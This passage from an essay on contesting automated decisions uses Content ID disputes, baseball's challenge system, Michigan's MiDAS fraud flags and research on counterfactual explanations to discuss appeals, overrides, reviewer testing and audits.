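Appeals provide a different kind of evidence, which people often misread. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with works that copyright holders have registered and lets them claim matches. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims and that over 65% of all disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

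If uploaders won 65% of the disputes over automated claims, they defeated only about 0.35% of all automated claims. Nobody tested the undisputed 99.46%. Most of them may be correct, or many uploaders may not have noticed the claim or may have thought a dispute too risky. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the wins also include disputes that the copyright holder didn't answer in time, so an uploader can win without anyone deciding who was right.

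In baseball, unlike in copyright, the success rate of appeals can be compared with the rate of error, because cameras measure every pitch whether or not anyone appeals. Under the system the American major leagues adopted in 2026, an umpire makes each call and players can ask a machine to overrule it. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, found that the machine overturned 53.6% of 8,447 challenged calls. Measured against a fixed strike zone, umpires were wrong on only about 20% of pitches near its edge, so the success rate of challenges greatly overstates how often umpires erred.

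Players also left many mistakes unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it between 19% and 30% of the time, and the fielding side between 31% and 65%. Their decisions were much more closely related to what they could see from where they stood than to the size of the mistake. Here a machine corrects people, but when people correct a machine, the success rate also depends on which mistakes those affected can recognise.

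An authority that wants to know its error rate has to check decisions nobody challenged. Michigan's MiDAS system began handling unemployment claims in October 2013, and by 2015 its algorithm had labeled 40,195 claims as fraudulent. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that a later investigation found about 85% of those labels to be false. Where officials worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false, so human involvement roughly halved the rate of false accusations but still left it close to half.

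### Three places where a mistake can be

A baseball player who challenges a call has seen the pitch, but someone refused by an automated system may see only the refusal. What she needs to know to appeal depends on where the mistake is.

The facts in a challenger's file may be wrong. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers a case that ombudsman staff raised about Avola, a tool that advises Dutch caseworkers on benefits. If a government record is out of date, the tool may recommend refusing someone who qualifies, and she will lose the benefit unless the caseworker notices. She could easily spot the error if she saw the record, but the caseworker, who doesn't know her, might see nothing odd about it.

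The rule may also be wrong even when the facts are right, as with Robodebt's averaging or any program that issued 300 tickets for three hills. A challenger then needs the rule, or enough worked cases to infer it. A model that is right about most people can still be wrong about one. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a man, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. To contest the prediction, he has to know that the model based it on his diet and understand why the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

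Finally, the designers may have chosen the wrong thing to predict. A health system may want to find the sickest patients but train its model to predict who will cost the most, because it has records of costs. Someone who could never afford a doctor will have low costs however ill she is. Correcting her data will not help her, because her file and the prediction of her costs can both be accurate. She would have to know what the model predicts, and an auditor, rather than a patient, would have to compare many patients to show how costs and illness diverge.

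### "You would have been approved if"

Organisations often explain a decision by describing a change that would have reversed it, such as "you would have been approved if your income were higher". Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is easy to produce and understand, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal workings. The EU Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

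Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage to anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their income. Aisha's file shows payments of $1,800 and an income of $4,000, or 45%. The bank correctly tells her that it would have approved her with an income of $4,500, since $1,800 is 40% of that. But the file still includes a $300 monthly payment on a car loan she has paid off. Her real payments are $1,500, or 37.5% of her income, and the bank should have approved her. The explanation gives her no reason to suspect the error, so she may look for a better-paid job instead of challenging the decision.

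An explanation about her payments would have exposed the error, for example if she had been told that $1,600 would have been low enough. Huang and Grote, whose example this adapts, point out that errors in data are more or less random, so nobody can ensure that each person gets the explanation that would expose the error in their file. Showing her the file would be more reliable.

Counterfactual explanations are better at exposing discrimination. A rejected job applicant who learns that he would have had an interview if he were white has good grounds for a complaint. But he will learn this only if someone checks and tells him. A model might treat white women and black men fairly and still penalise black women, so testing race and sex separately isn't enough. With three characteristics that can each change in one way, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer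 that chooses which explanation to give can avoid mentioning any of these combinations.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a model refuses a man who earns $4,000 a month but would accept an otherwise identical man who earns $4,010. If people so alike should get the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be accepting the second man, in which case the refusal was correct. Sharp lines can also be right, as when a bank lends to people of 18 but not 17.

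They prove similar results for two other common methods. LIME estimates which facts push the score up or down for people like the applicant, and Anchors searches for a set of facts that is enough to settle the decision. If LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan would raise an applicant's chances, something is probably wrong with how the model scores people like her, but its decision about her may still be right.

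The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Huang and Grote ask whether an explanation gives someone enough to demand a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it gives a reviewer enough to reverse the decision. A strange explanation can justify a review even if it doesn't show whether the decision should be reversed.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should change a decision by the organisation's own standards. One is a wrong fact whose correction changes the result, like Aisha's car loan. Another is disagreement about a particular person between models that are equally accurate overall. Such models differ because developers make many arbitrary choices in training them. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 such models, and 40 of them would have accepted an applicant whom its own model refused.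 Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 of the 100 are wrong about her, and the bank has no good reason to think that its own model is right.

The remaining kind is a relevant fact that the model didn't consider. A student flagged by software for cheating can bring her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, which can clear her even if the software judged the essay as well as anyone could from the text alone.

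The man who drove his wife to hospital has this kind of evidence. The camera measured his speed correctly and the limit was right, so an explanation of how the system reached its decision would not help him. He needs someone to consider a fact that isn't in the record.

Both papers recommend letting people in Aisha's position test the model with facts they choose. If she enters payments of $1,500 and the model approves her, she only has to prove that the figure is right. Huang and Grote would add a caseworker who knows the model and can suggest what to ask, because Yaojun might not realise that his blood disorder is relevant. They admit that this costs more than an automatic explanation. Organisations would also have to limit the number of questions, since enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private data about other people. Applicants who learn how a score works may also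 change their circumstances to raise it, which is easier for people with money.

None of the three kinds of evidence covers a bad choice of what to predict, because Freiesleben and colleagues hold the organisation to its own aims without asking whether those aims are good. Alfrink and colleagues take a wider view in *Contestable AI by design* (2023). They want designers to plan for challenges, and for people who can respond to them, throughout a system's development and use, instead of adding a complaints form at the end. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for an impartial second review with published deadlines, and for remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result.

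### Overrides and suspended penalties

Most of these remedies come too late for a man driving his wife to hospital in a car that can't exceed the speed limit. Only an override can get her there sooner. If the car records that he used it, he also gets a hearing that the limiter alone doesn't give him, because the authority can ask him why and he can explain himself to a person, as he would have at the roadside.

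Other drivers will also use the override to get to work on time. Washington State's monthly allowance is simple, but baseball's rule for challenges is better. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when it fails. Similarly, a driver could get back any override that a reviewer accepted as an emergency. Drivers would still need a way to exceed the allowance in an emergency, perhaps with a heavier penalty for those who had no good reason.

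Someone would have to read the explanations. If 10,000 drivers with limiters each used the override three times a month and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 60,000 hours a year, or the work of about 35 full-time staff. Reviewing one use in ten at random, along with every use that ended in a crash, would need only a few people. Drivers would know that they might have to answer for any use of the override.

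If a camera fines the man instead, he doesn't need an override. Suspending the fine until someone has heard him would stop the penalty from taking effect too early. Suspending a £100 fine helps him only a little, and the authority loses little by waiting, except that some people will appeal only to delay payment. Suspension would help more if an authority had ordered a limiter for his car on the basis of a forecast. If his challenge was still pending on the night of the birth, his car would work normally. But so would the car of a dangerous driver who had challenged his own order, so a quick hearing would be safer than a long suspension.

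The balance is different for benefits. Suppose an agency suspects 1,000 people of fraud, each receives $500 a month, and a review takes three months. If 85% of the suspicions are false, as in Michigan, continuing to pay everyone gives $225,000 to people who aren't entitled to it, while stopping the payments withholds $1,275,000 from people who are. If only 5% are false, continuing to pay gives $1,425,000 to people who aren't entitled to it, and stopping withholds $75,000 from people who are. The agency may be able to recover wrongly paid money from later payments, which would reduce the cost of continuing to pay. An agency that doesn't know its error rate can't tell which policy does more harm.

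### Better reviewers, and tests for them

Independent reviewers with time and authority would fix the hearing itself, but the usual objection is that this takes too much time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that real oversight of general-purpose AI takes the time and expertise the software was meant to save. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who were supposed to oversee an AI that graded tests mostly started regrading the tests themselves.

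The Los Angeles figures suggest that the cost of longer reviews can still be reasonable. The court sends up to 30,000 of these debt cases a year for review, which takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The audit's trained readers needed about 14 minutes per case. At that pace the reviews would take roughly 7,000 hours, so the court would need about three more full-time lawyers. At the audit's rate of 4%, around 1,200 of those cases a year may have a defect that should have stopped the judgment. One lawyer would miss more defects than the three readers who checked each case in the audit, but three salaries still look cheap compared with that many wrongful judgments.

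Successful appeals also take longer to review. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals at an online marketplace and found that the 19 successful ones took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the rest. An office that rewards reviewers for speed will therefore push them towards refusal. The hospital driver's appeal needs several such steps, which may include telephoning the hospital. The reviewer also needs the authority to accept necessity as a reason.

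An authority can find out how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors among their cases, as researchers do. It has to plant correct decisions too, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. The errors should include mistakes in applying the rule, which people find much harder to spot than wrong digits. A reviewer who catches only half of all mistakes will still catch seven or more out of ten in about one test in six, so the authority should combine the results of many tests before judging anyone. It should use invented cases so that no real person waits for a decision during a test. An outside body should write them, because an authority that sets its own test can make it easy.

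A test made only of faulty camera readings would not show whether review helps someone like the hospital driver, whose reading was accurate. A good test would pair accurate readings with both convincing and unconvincing emergencies, to see whether reviewers read the explanations at all. The experiments on automation bias provide little evidence on this, since nearly all of them test whether people can recognise a wrong answer, not whether they will make a fair exception to a right one.

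### Using appeals to correct the rule

If the man wins, the authority can change how it treats the next driver. It might add a box for medical emergencies to the form and have a person read those replies before it demands payment. This costs little and saves the next couple an appeal. If several appeals show that the rule is wrong, the authority should also reopen earlier cases, including those of people who never complained, although this can cost a great deal.

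Appeals alone are a poor guide to which rules need changing, because the people who appeal are not typical. The Psyche article discusses the exam grades that British authorities and the International Baccalaureate estimated by formula in 2020. If richer parents appeal more often, more of their children's low grades will be raised. Some of those grades may have been correct, and raising them would add errors. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high. An authority that adjusted its formula to reduce complaints would therefore favour those families. The article recommends regular audits of the whole system, enforced by a regulator or ombudsman, rather than relying on individual appeals.

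Audits cost money, and sometimes the authority profits from not doing them. In Michigan, the agency's income rose from $3 million to $69 million as the system accused more people of fraud. An outside auditor is more likely than the authority to look for mistakes that bring the authority money.

Even a good audit might miss the hospital driver if he had paid without challenging the fine, because an auditor who compared the photographs with the fines would find that his was correct. To learn how many drivers had a good excuse and didn't use it, the authority would have to pick some paid fines at random, ask those drivers why they had been speeding, and promise that their answers could only help them.
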